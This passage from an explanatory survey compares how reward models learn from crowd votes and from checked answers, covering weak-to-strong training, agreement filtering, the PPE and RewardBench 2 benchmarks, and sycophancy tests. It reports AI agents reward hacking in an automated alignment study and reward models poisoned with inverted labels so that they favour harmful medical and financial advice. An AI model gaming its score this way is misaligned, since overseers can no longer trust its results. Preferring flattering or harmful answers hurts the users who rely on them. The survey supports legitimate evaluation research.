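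Le and colleagues then tested each student on the other datasets in its category, where it scored an average of 6.4 points below a strong model trained on gold labels. Only about 1.2 of those points came from the weak labels, and the other 5.2 remained even when the student learned from gold labels in its first dataset. Much of what a reward model learns from one group's choices doesn't carry over to another dataset, whether or not the labels contain mistakes. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

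In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reported a much higher PGR (performance gap recovered) on a dataset of chat preferences. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 23%. A team of AI agents based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, then reached 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained on labels from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion.

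The evidence from this result that students can overcome errors in their labels is weaker than it looks. Calculating a PGR requires gold labels, and the agents used the PGR to decide which methods to pursue. Information from the gold labels could therefore influence the choice of method even if the student never trained on them. Anthropic also describes unexpected reward hacking, in which the agents raised their score without solving the intended problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

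### Training on pairs where raters agree

An obvious remedy for raters' errors is to keep only the pairs on which raters agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. On one pair, 22 raters split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip. On another, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

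Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 pairs. The first used pairs with the highest rater agreement, the second used pairs with the lowest, the third used a balanced spread of agreement levels, and the fourth used a random sample. They tested the models on 1,267 other comparisons from the same raters. The model trained on low-agreement pairs did clearly worst. When raters split almost evenly, the majority label is close to random, and 2,000 such labels are evidently too few for the errors to cancel. The model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on high-agreement pairs. Gooding and Mansoor argue that obvious choices teach a model only superficial differences.

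They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The figures are for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
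| Balanced spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model that best predicted the raters' labels ranked third of four in matching experts on whether a summary was faithful to the article. If this result is reliable, choosing a reward model by its accuracy on crowd labels could select one that is worse at judging factual consistency. But the random sample also contains a range of agreement levels, and the model trained on it scored 0.69 on factual consistency, about twice the 0.35 scored by the model trained on the balanced set. With only one model for each training set, chance could account for much of the difference.

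Raters can also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. In the earlier example with easy and hard pairs, suppose three raters label each pair and the developers keep only the unanimous labels. The share of wrong labels falls from 30% for single raters to about 15%. On the hard pairs that remain, however, it rises from 70% to 93%, because three raters are far more likely to agree on the appealing wrong answer (0.7³) than on the correct one (0.3³). The filter removes most of the random errors but makes the shared ones more consistent, and therefore easier for a model to learn.

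Removing the hard pairs would avoid this, but the model would then have to work out the hard cases from the easy ones. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with chess, training models only on easy puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on those puzzles and on somewhat harder ones, but they did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

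Developers can use rater agreement to set how far apart a pair's scores should be, instead of discarding pairs. They usually train on the majority's choice, which loses this information because a narrow majority and a unanimous one produce the same label. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way scored pairs that divided raters almost as decisively as pairs on which raters agreed, and that training on every individual label did not solve the problem.

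Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model judge each training pair ten times and calculated a margin, m = |k − 5| / 5, where k is the number of judgements favouring the first answer. An 8–2 split gives a margin of 0.6 and a 5–5 split gives zero. During training they subtracted the margin from the score gap, so the reward model had to separate the answers further when the judgements agreed. They asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would choose each answer in 150 test pairs. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

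Kaufmann and colleagues developed a method that ranks comparisons by strength of preference, using signals such as agreement or response time. In simulations, it matched the usual training method with 61 to 83% of the data. The simulated raters made random errors, which would have cancelled out anyway, so the method only made more efficient use of those labels. Padmakumar and colleagues measured success by popularity, so their improvement is in predicting approval. Neither result is evidence of better performance on conflict pairs.

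### Errors that spread to other subjects

A reward model can also apply an error to subjects that were absent from its mislabelled pairs. Puri and Prakash (2026) showed this in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* with two leading Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. They trained each model further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the label always favoured the harmful answer.

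The researchers set these labels themselves, without raters, by marking the harmful answer as the winner in every pair. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote the questions and harmful answers, then wrote sound answers separately so that the two would not read like deliberate opposites. Before labeling the pairs, the researchers checked that the two answers were similar in length and in how much they hedged. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure during a fever. Both answers identify the likely cause, but the sound one says a doctor should see the child that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital, which a worried parent might well prefer to hear.

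Puri and Prakash tested with 799 new pairs on eight subjects, written by a different language model, Claude Opus 4.8. They also trained a comparison model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher, for five of the subjects and overall.

| Subject of the test | Before | Politeness training | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
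|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0 | 22.2 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Financial | 0 | 3.0 | 83.0 | 100 |
| Home and DIY safety | 0 | 11.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Legal | 0 | 13.0 | 97.0 | 100 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2.0 | 55.0 | 90.0 |
| All eight subjects | 0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |

The Qwen-based model gave similar results. The harmful preference therefore did not average out, and it extended beyond the subject of the training pairs. The small rise after politeness training may come from the style of those pairs, since the politer answers were longer, more hedged and less specific.

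The researchers traced the reversal to the last step of the score calculation. A model of this type represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The score depends on the angle between this arrow and a fixed direction, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. Before the extra training, sound answers in the Llama-based model averaged about 78 degrees and harmful ones about 93, giving average scores of roughly 30 and −7. All three kinds of extra training, including training on politeness, brought both groups to within about 1.2 degrees of 90, so their scores were only a few points apart. A difference of about two degrees in the harmful answers' angle was then enough to make them score higher than the sound ones, which happened only in the models trained on harmful labels. Narrow training of any kind may therefore make a reward model's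 earlier preferences easier to overturn.

The error didn't spread to every kind of harm. On the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, the Llama-based model's score fell from 96.3 to 89.8 after the financial training and to 85.3 after the medical training, still far from a reversal. On open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, it favoured the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. The models had apparently learned to prefer plausible bad advice, mostly when people asked for help. Their overall *RewardBench 2* scores fell by only about five points and remained above that of the original Qwen-based model, so a developer who checked only the overall score could easily miss the change.

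Crowd labels are much less one-sided than the labels in this experiment. Most crowd raters' errors sit among correct labels on similar questions, and those correct labels would work against such a reversal. Puri and Prakash did not mix correct and inverted labels, so their results can't show how many shared errors would cause a reversal. Their models had already learned from 26 million curated pairs, and the harmful pairs came last, with no later training to correct their effect. A developer who finished training with a small specialist dataset whose labellers all held the same misconception would come much closer to these conditions.

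## Benchmarks that score reward models on crowd votes and on checked answers

Developers rarely know which errors in their training labels most raters shared, but anyone can test a finished reward model against both crowd votes and checked answers. Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), that uses crowd votes in one half and checked answers in the other. Among the reward models of 2024, how well a model predicted votes was a poor guide to how well it recognised correct answers, especially in code, where some models did no better than chance. The best newer models score higher on both halves.

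### The two halves

For the crowd-vote half of the benchmark, Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that 20 popular chatbots appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then drew 16,038 pairs from the rest. Just over half of the prompts are in English, and 2,564 involve mathematics. The number of people who voted is uncertain. The researchers report 6,120 voters, but they give the same number for a separate set of 12,190 votes, and their average of 1.99 votes per person fits only that set.

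Each pair has a single vote, so disagreement among visitors keeps the highest attainable score below 100% by an unknown amount. Visitors vote on answers to their own questions, which some ask because they don't know the answer.

The researchers took the questions for the checked half from five existing tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MATH has mathematics problems, MBPP-Plus has tasks that require writing short Python functions, and IFEval has instructions for which a program can check whether an answer complies. Four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, answered up to 500 questions from each test, 32 times per question. The researchers dropped most questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. They kept 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, a total of 81,760 answers.

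The answers to each prompt come from one language model, so they tend to look more alike than answers from two different chatbots. The model also wasn't told to make the errors in them. Some models' errors are harder to detect than others'. In one comparison, all 13 reward models were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers came from GPT-4o mini than when they came from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

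On MBPP-Plus, some language models kept writing almost identical programs. The researchers therefore prompted these models to add comments explaining each part of the code, which made the answers longer and more varied. The comments may have affected the results on code, where length mattered a great deal.

### Accuracy and best-of-K

Frick and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy by drawing five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. This gives about 2,560 pairs per test, so chance can shift a score by about two percentage points, and somewhat more because pairs from the same prompt resemble each other.

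Their other main measure, best-of-K, imitates best-of-N sampling. For each K from 1 to 32, it takes K of a prompt's answers at random and looks at the one that the reward model scores highest:

score(K) = average of g(highest-scoring answer among the K)

where g is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At K = 1 there is nothing to choose between, so the score is simply the share of correct answers. A perfect selector would find a correct answer whenever the K answers included one. The researchers record the highest point of a reward model's curve, its value at K = 32, and its average squared distance from the perfect selector.

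The curve can fall as K grows. If a few wrong answers receive very high scores, drawing more answers makes it more likely that one of them is sampled and chosen. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among Claude 3 Haiku's answers, it picked a correct one 56.5% of the time at its best, averaged over the five tests, but only 46.2% of the time at K = 32. Athene-RM-70B, the strongest reward model in the study, fell much less, from 63.3% to 60.5%. Pairwise accuracy can hide this weakness because it counts every pair equally, while best-of-K depends only on the top-scored answer.

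### Scores of the 2024 models

The table covers the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues also used to train policies, ordered by their agreement with votes. It also includes a baseline that scores answers only by length, with longer answers higher. The first three columns show the percentage of votes that each model predicted, and the others show its accuracy on checked pairs.

| Reward model | All votes | Votes on maths | Votes on code | MATH | MBPP-Plus (code) | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) |
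|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 79 | 68 | 59 | 77 | 62 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 71 | 62 | 55 | 68 | 57 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 70 | 52 | 57 | 64 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 73 | 44 | 55 | 67 | 64 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 62.6 | 62.1 | 70 | 58 | 57 | 68 | 62 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 71 | 54 | 57 | 66 | 58 |
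| Length only | 59.8 | 57.5 | 61.4 | 50 | 31 | 48 | 48 | 52 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61.6 | 57.9 | 65 | 49 | 57 | 70 | 63 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 68 | 74 | 55 | 62 | 62 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 63 | 59 | 53 | 54 | 54 |

The subject of a prompt has little effect on how often reward models agree with crowd votes, but a large effect on their accuracy on checked answers. Athene-RM-70B predicted between 66% and 69% of votes on prompts about mathematics, code and other subjects, while its accuracy on checked answers ranged from 59% in graduate science (GPQA) to 79% in mathematics. No reward model scored above 59% on GPQA, so none could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones at that level.

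Length predicted votes nearly as well as many of the reward models did. A baseline that always picks the longer answer beat three of the nine models on votes overall and five on code prompts. On the checked code answers, the baseline scored 31%. Always picking the shorter program would have scored about 69%, higher than all but one of the reward models.

This makes a good score on code hard to interpret. OffsetBias, whose training data was meant to remove biases, scored 74%. It may judge programs well, or much of its score may come from not favouring long answers. Poor scores are easier to interpret, because a model that knew nothing about programming should score 50%. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44%, which suggests that it rewarded some feature of the wrong programs. Two smaller reward models, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward and Starling-RM-7B-Alpha, also tended to score wrong programs above correct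 ones.

A preference for longer answers may explain part of this. InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with only 45.8% of the votes in which the visitor chose the shorter answer. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward agreed with 62.7% of them, the most of any reward model, but still scored only 49% on code, so it must have had some other difficulty with programs.

The best-of-K results show how these scores would matter in practice. The length rule's highest score on code was 56.8%. Because it picks wrong programs more often than chance, that peak almost certainly comes at K = 1, so about 57% of the programs must have been correct before any selection. InternLM2-7B-Reward peaked at 56.2% and Nemotron at 56.7%, so developers would have gained nothing by using either model to select programs. Athene-RM-70B reached 74.8% and OffsetBias 81.9%.

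The models also rank differently on the two halves. OffsetBias ranks eighth of the nine on votes and second on the average of the five checked tests, while InternLM2-7B-Reward ranks fourth on votes and eighth on checks. Spearman's rank correlation between the two halves, which has the same scale as Kendall's, is about 0.4. It is about 0.6 when the checked half includes only mathematics and 0.15 when it includes only code. With nine models, chance could produce any of these figures, but among these models, agreement with votes was a poor guide to which one could recognise working code.

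### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

Athene-RM-70B matched 68.6% of crowd votes on mathematics prompts and 79% of the checked labels on MATH. These figures do not show whether it favors the correct answer when the crowd prefers the wrong one, because the formula for conflict pairs requires both labels on the same pairs, and these votes and checks belong to different pairs.

Either kind of model could produce the 79% score. A model that perfectly predicts approval would score 79% if most people would pick the correct answer on 79% of the MATH pairs, and a model that tracks correctness would score the same if it misjudged about a fifth of the problems. Telling them apart would require crowd votes on the checked answers, or correctness checks of the answers that visitors voted on.

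The vote score is also lower for reasons unrelated to correctness. Two chatbots will often both solve a visitor's problem, and the vote then records which explanation the visitor found clearer. Random errors in single votes lower the score further. A reward model could therefore score ten points higher on checked answers than on votes even if it had learned only which answers people like.

### Newer reward models on both halves

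Developers have since reported PPE scores for many more models. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 21 of them, taking some results from earlier work and running the other tests themselves. They also used JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, with questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 270. The table gives some of the results, along with average scores on *RewardBench 2*, where most questions have four answers to choose from.

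| Model | PPE votes | PPE checks | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 67.7 | 67.1 | 59.8 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 67.3 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B (generative) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 64.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 76.7 |
| DRM-Multi-8B | 62.5 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 65.6 |
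| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.2 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 52.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 76.7 |

The top-scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, beats Athene-RM-70B by four points on crowd votes and six on checked answers, with about a ninth of the parameters. It scores the wrong answer higher in a quarter of checked pairs. Only its average over the five tests is available here, but a chance-level score of 50% on code is unlikely, because the other four tests would then have to average 81%.

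People and AI systems together curated the Skywork-V2 series' 26 million training pairs, so the model is not a clean example of what reward models learn from ordinary raters. If the curation removed labels that favoured wrong answers, the model's accuracy may come from the curation as much as from the original choices.

Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between scores on crowd votes and scores on checked answers is moderate, at about 0.5, with large exceptions. DeepSeek-GRM-27B ranks fourth on crowd votes and nineteenth on checked answers, and OffsetBias ranks nineteenth and fourth. The models at the very top do well on both, but further down the list, a model's score on votes gives little indication of its score on checked answers.

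Code remains the most erratic subject. The researchers' own model, DRM-Multi-8B, produces a range of possible scores for an answer instead of a single number. It shares its training data and underlying language model with ArmoRM, so the two differ mainly in the part that turns the model's representation into a score. They are within a point of each other on mathematics, science and general knowledge, but on code DRM-Multi-8B scores 65.3% and ArmoRM 54.2%. The gap could come from a change in how the model treats length or comments, since a different scoring part is unlikely to have taught it to program. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

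On JudgeBench, the two LLM judges did best in mathematics, at 68.4% for GPT-4o and 61.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In code they scored 49.1% and 48.3%, and in knowledge about 52% each. These figures need some caution because the overall scores reported with the subject breakdown, 54.3% and 54.6%, are well below the 59.8% and 64.8% in the main comparison. Both judges are also 2024 models, far weaker than the language models of late 2026.

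### Reasoning before judging

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative one can write out its own solution to the problem, then compare the answers with it. If this accounted for the progress on benchmarks with checked answers, models that reason should score highest on those benchmarks, and their advantage should be largest on problems whose solutions are easy to work out.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found that language models often fail to use what they know when they judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct misjudged 37% of pairs on problems it could solve by itself, averaged over the mathematics, science and general knowledge tests in PPE. In one example, it correctly answered 10 to a question about a graph, but as a judge it then praised an answer of 4 and marked down the answer of 10. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose to around 95% for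 every model they tried.

They then trained the Qwen model to solve each problem before giving its verdict. Half of the reward was for choosing the right answer and half for solving the problem correctly. For prompts with no single correct answer, such as requests for creative writing, another reward model scored the solution. The share of solvable problems that the model misjudged fell from 37% to 21%. After training, it was 12% in mathematics and 33% on GPQA. Some of the GPQA failures may not be errors of judgement, because GPQA questions have four options and a lucky guess counts as solving the problem.

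The choice of training data had a large effect on the balance between votes and checks:

| Training data | PPE checks | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 56.7 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 62.8 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics and knowledge questions | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics, knowledge questions and human preferences | 65.5 | 64.3 |

Training on mathematics alone made the model better at recognising correct answers and worse at predicting votes. Two other judges of similar size also scored higher on checked answers than on votes. RRM-7B scored 64.6% on checked answers and 58.8% on votes, and a version of RM-R1 built on a DeepSeek reasoning model scored 64.7% and 53.5%. Sun and colleagues used at most 512 examples from any one part of the benchmark, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but these gaps are larger.

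The maths-trained model may have become worse at judging ordinary conversation, which would lower its score on votes because most of them concern subjects other than maths. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model rejected popular wrong answers. In the last row, adding human preferences raised both scores, so developers can gain accuracy without giving up agreement with voters. Those preferences came from HelpSteer3, whose annotators needed relevant qualifications to judge science, mathematics and code, so the gain on checked answers may be partly due to their expertise.

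Instructions can affect a judge's accuracy as much as training does. Frick and colleagues gave LLM judges two sets of instructions, taken from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer on 86% of MATH pairs with the Arena-Hard instructions and 63% with the AlpacaEval ones, so it could recognise correct solutions in mathematics, but how often it did depended on the wording. On code it scored 54% and 52%, so neither set helped much.

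Reasoning therefore explains some of the progress in mathematics but not the whole rise. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B writes no reasoning but scores 75.1% on checks, almost ten points above the best small judge trained to reason. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which does write out an assessment, has one of the lowest check scores among the 21 models.

### RewardBench 2 by subject

*RewardBench 2* has no crowd votes, but it scores different skills separately, which helps show where models have improved. Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Using unpublished questions lowers the risk that a model was trained on them, a risk that Frick and colleagues acknowledge for their own benchmark.

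Its six parts are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. In the factuality part, some wrong answers are natural mistakes and others come from models told to insert subtle errors. The focus part tests for answers that miss the point of the question, which the researchers produced by slightly rewriting the prompt and having a model answer the altered version. The ties part has questions with several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and does not strongly favour one correct answer over another. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six parts, so the 102 ties prompts count as much in total as the 475 factuality prompts.

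The table shows the three parts closest to the checked half of PPE. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (LLM judge) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 |
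| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |

The two Skywork models come from the same developer and use language models of the same family and size, so the difference in their scores comes mostly from a year of improvements in data and training. The newer model scored about 15 points higher on both facts and mathematics, and about 24 points higher on precise instructions. It gained only two to three points on safety and focus, where the older model already scored above 93%. Both models still score lowest on precise instructions, although a short program can check whether a response follows them. That score has a margin of error of about seven points because it is based on only 160 prompts.

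Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, leads by 12 points in mathematics but trails the newer Skywork model by nine points on factuality. Reasoning lets a judge work out a calculation, but it can't provide a name or date the judge never learned. The factuality labels may also contain errors, since they came from language models.

A high score on *RewardBench 2* doesn't guarantee a high score on PPE. QRM-Gemma-2-27B averages 76.7 on *RewardBench 2* but scores near chance on both halves of PPE. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averages 75.8 on *RewardBench 2* and about 56% on each half of PPE. One possible reason is that many wrong answers in *RewardBench 2* come from a different model or a deliberately altered prompt, so they may differ from the correct answer in ways unrelated to the error. In PPE, the right and wrong answers come from the same model and prompt. A policy in training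 also produces answers that closely resemble one another, so the PPE pairs are closer to what a reward model has to judge in use.

### Agreement with Arena users in 2026

More recent votes suggest that the Skywork-V2 models predict people's choices less well than their PPE scores imply. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B with a private reward model from LM Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. The private model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human preferences. The paper tested both models on the same votes, excluding ties.

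| Prompts | Pairs | LM Arena's model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9 | 57.3 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5 | 70.8 |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5 | 65.5 |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2 | 59.6 |

Across all 891 pairs, the Skywork model predicted 62% of votes, compared with 70.6% on PPE. The newer prompts may be harder to judge because Li and colleagues selected many of them from a collection of expert-level questions. Skywork's developers may also have used the public PPE votes, directly or indirectly, while improving their model. The coding and mathematics samples are small, with margins of error of about six to eight points, but LM Arena's model is well ahead in both.

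Votes on mathematics are evidently much more predictable than votes on code. When one of two solutions to a problem is wrong, visitors can often see that the final answers differ and work out or look up which is right. When comparing two programs, they may not run either. If so, a model trained on votes would get a strong signal about correctness in mathematics and a weak one in code, which would fit the wide spread of code scores in PPE.

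The gap between predicting votes and recognising correct answers has therefore narrowed most clearly in mathematics, where the best models now do well on both. There is less evidence for code, and it is less encouraging. The strongest public model predicted only 57% of the newer votes on coding prompts, where chance would give 50%, and Wang and colleagues report no separate score for it on checked programs. Progress is least evident in graduate-level science, where DRM-Multi-8B scored 57.5% on GPQA in 2026, compared with 59% for Athene-RM-70B two years earlier.

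Li and colleagues also had both reward models score answers from 18 language models, and compared the resulting rankings with the language models' results on checked benchmarks. Each language model's rank is based on an average over hundreds of answers, and the checked questions differ from the ones the reward models scored. The last row uses the public Arena leaderboards, which come directly from people's votes.

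| Rank correlation with checked benchmarks | Coding | Mathematics | Other specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Scores from LM Arena's model | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Votes on the public leaderboards | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The reward model that predicts votes better also matches the ranking from checked answers much more closely. It matches that ranking about as closely as the votes do in coding and specialist knowledge, and somewhat less closely in mathematics. A model that predicts approval would give this result, because its scores would track correctness to whatever extent votes do.

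## Tests that set a correct answer against a more appealing wrong one

PPE can't show whether a reward model scores the correct answer or the more appealing one higher when the two differ. Other researchers test this by pairing a correct answer with a wrong one that agrees with the user, looks more thorough or sounds more certain. Most reward models make many more mistakes on such pairs, though length and formatting have little effect on the best recent ones. Crowd raters judged the pairs in only one of these experiments. In the others, the researchers assumed that people would find the wrong answer more appealing.

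### Misconceptions and agreeable answers

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study of sycophancy, or seeking human approval in unwanted ways, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, and from a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and the researchers reviewed them. They then asked Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, how likely each misconception was to be true, and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by its estimates. The hardest were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

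In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of answer. A bare correction, written by a person, states only that the claim is wrong. An explained correction also gives the reasons. A sycophantic answer agrees with the user and argues convincingly for the claim. To make the sycophantic answers as strong as possible, the researchers had a language model write 4,096 per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

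The test used the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2, which was trained on human choices for helpfulness and AI judgements for harmlessness. It scored the sycophantic answer above the correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

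The 95% figure is weak evidence about how the reward model treats truth, because a bare correction, even when right, is a poor reply to someone who asked for a comment. The 45% figure compares two full answers, but the researchers gave the sycophantic answers an advantage by selecting the best of 4,096, which they did not do for the corrections. If persuasiveness followed a bell curve, the best of 4,096 answers would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. Gaps in the reward model's knowledge could also explain part of the result. The hardest misconceptions were by design those that Claude 2 itself tended to treat as true, and a reward model from the same developer may have had the same gaps.

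Five crowdworkers compared each explained correction with a sycophantic answer, without internet access or any other way to check facts. None of them had stated the misconception, so the sycophantic answers weren't flattering them personally. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose, and the reward model's accuracy fell in the same way. A reward model that predicts approval would produce this pattern, but so would one that tracks correctness with limited knowledge, because it would also make more mistakes on harder questions. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the reward model erred on the same misconceptions as the crowd's majority, which average rates at each level of difficulty can't show.

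Sharma and colleagues also had the reward model select from 4,096 answers to each misconception. A language model told to be sycophantic wrote the answers, though some refuted the misconception anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always selected a truthful answer when there was one still selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because the pool contained no truthful ones. For roughly half of these misconceptions, therefore, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

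The reward model had some ability to tell true answers from false ones that its ordinary scores did not reflect, so ignorance doesn't explain all of these failures. When the researchers started each conversation with an extra exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, the same model picked sycophantic answers less often.

However, averaged over all the misconceptions, choosing answers with the unmodified reward model gave fewer sycophantic ones than choosing at random. In a separate test, using the same reward model to choose among 32 ordinary answers per prompt also made a language model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem.

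People's choices in the training data favored both truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs, so a reward model could learn both preferences from them. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data collected by Bai and colleagues and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

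### Wrong suggestions on questions the model gets right

In a later experiment, reported in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They kept only those on which a reward model gave the correct option its highest score, so that ignorance of the answer could not explain its errors. They then changed the user's message to suggest an answer and recorded how often the reward model favored that answer. An ideal reward model would always favor a right suggestion and never a wrong one.

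| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion (%) | Sides with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

Some of these errors have nothing to do with agreeing with the user. The Llama-based Skywork model had answered all of its questions correctly, but it got 11% of them wrong after the user suggested the right answer. Any change to the prompt evidently disturbs the scores a little. Its error rate was still almost three times as high when the suggestion was wrong. For the Allen Institute's model, the error rate rose from under 1% to 58%.

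Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreement with a simple change to the models' internal representations. The change could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss. This would make sense if the models had learned to treat agreement as a sign of quality, because users are often right.

### Correctness crossed with style

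The most widely used test of this kind, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), concerns how answers are presented. The paper opens with three statements about Schrödinger's cat and the scores one reward model gave them. The correct statement, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false statement raised its score to 4.66.

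The benchmark has about 1,300 questions on chat, mathematics, code and safety. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each question repeatedly until it had produced one correct and one incorrect answer, judged by known results or unit tests. For chat, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked that the original was right and the altered version wrong. For safety, the better answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming.

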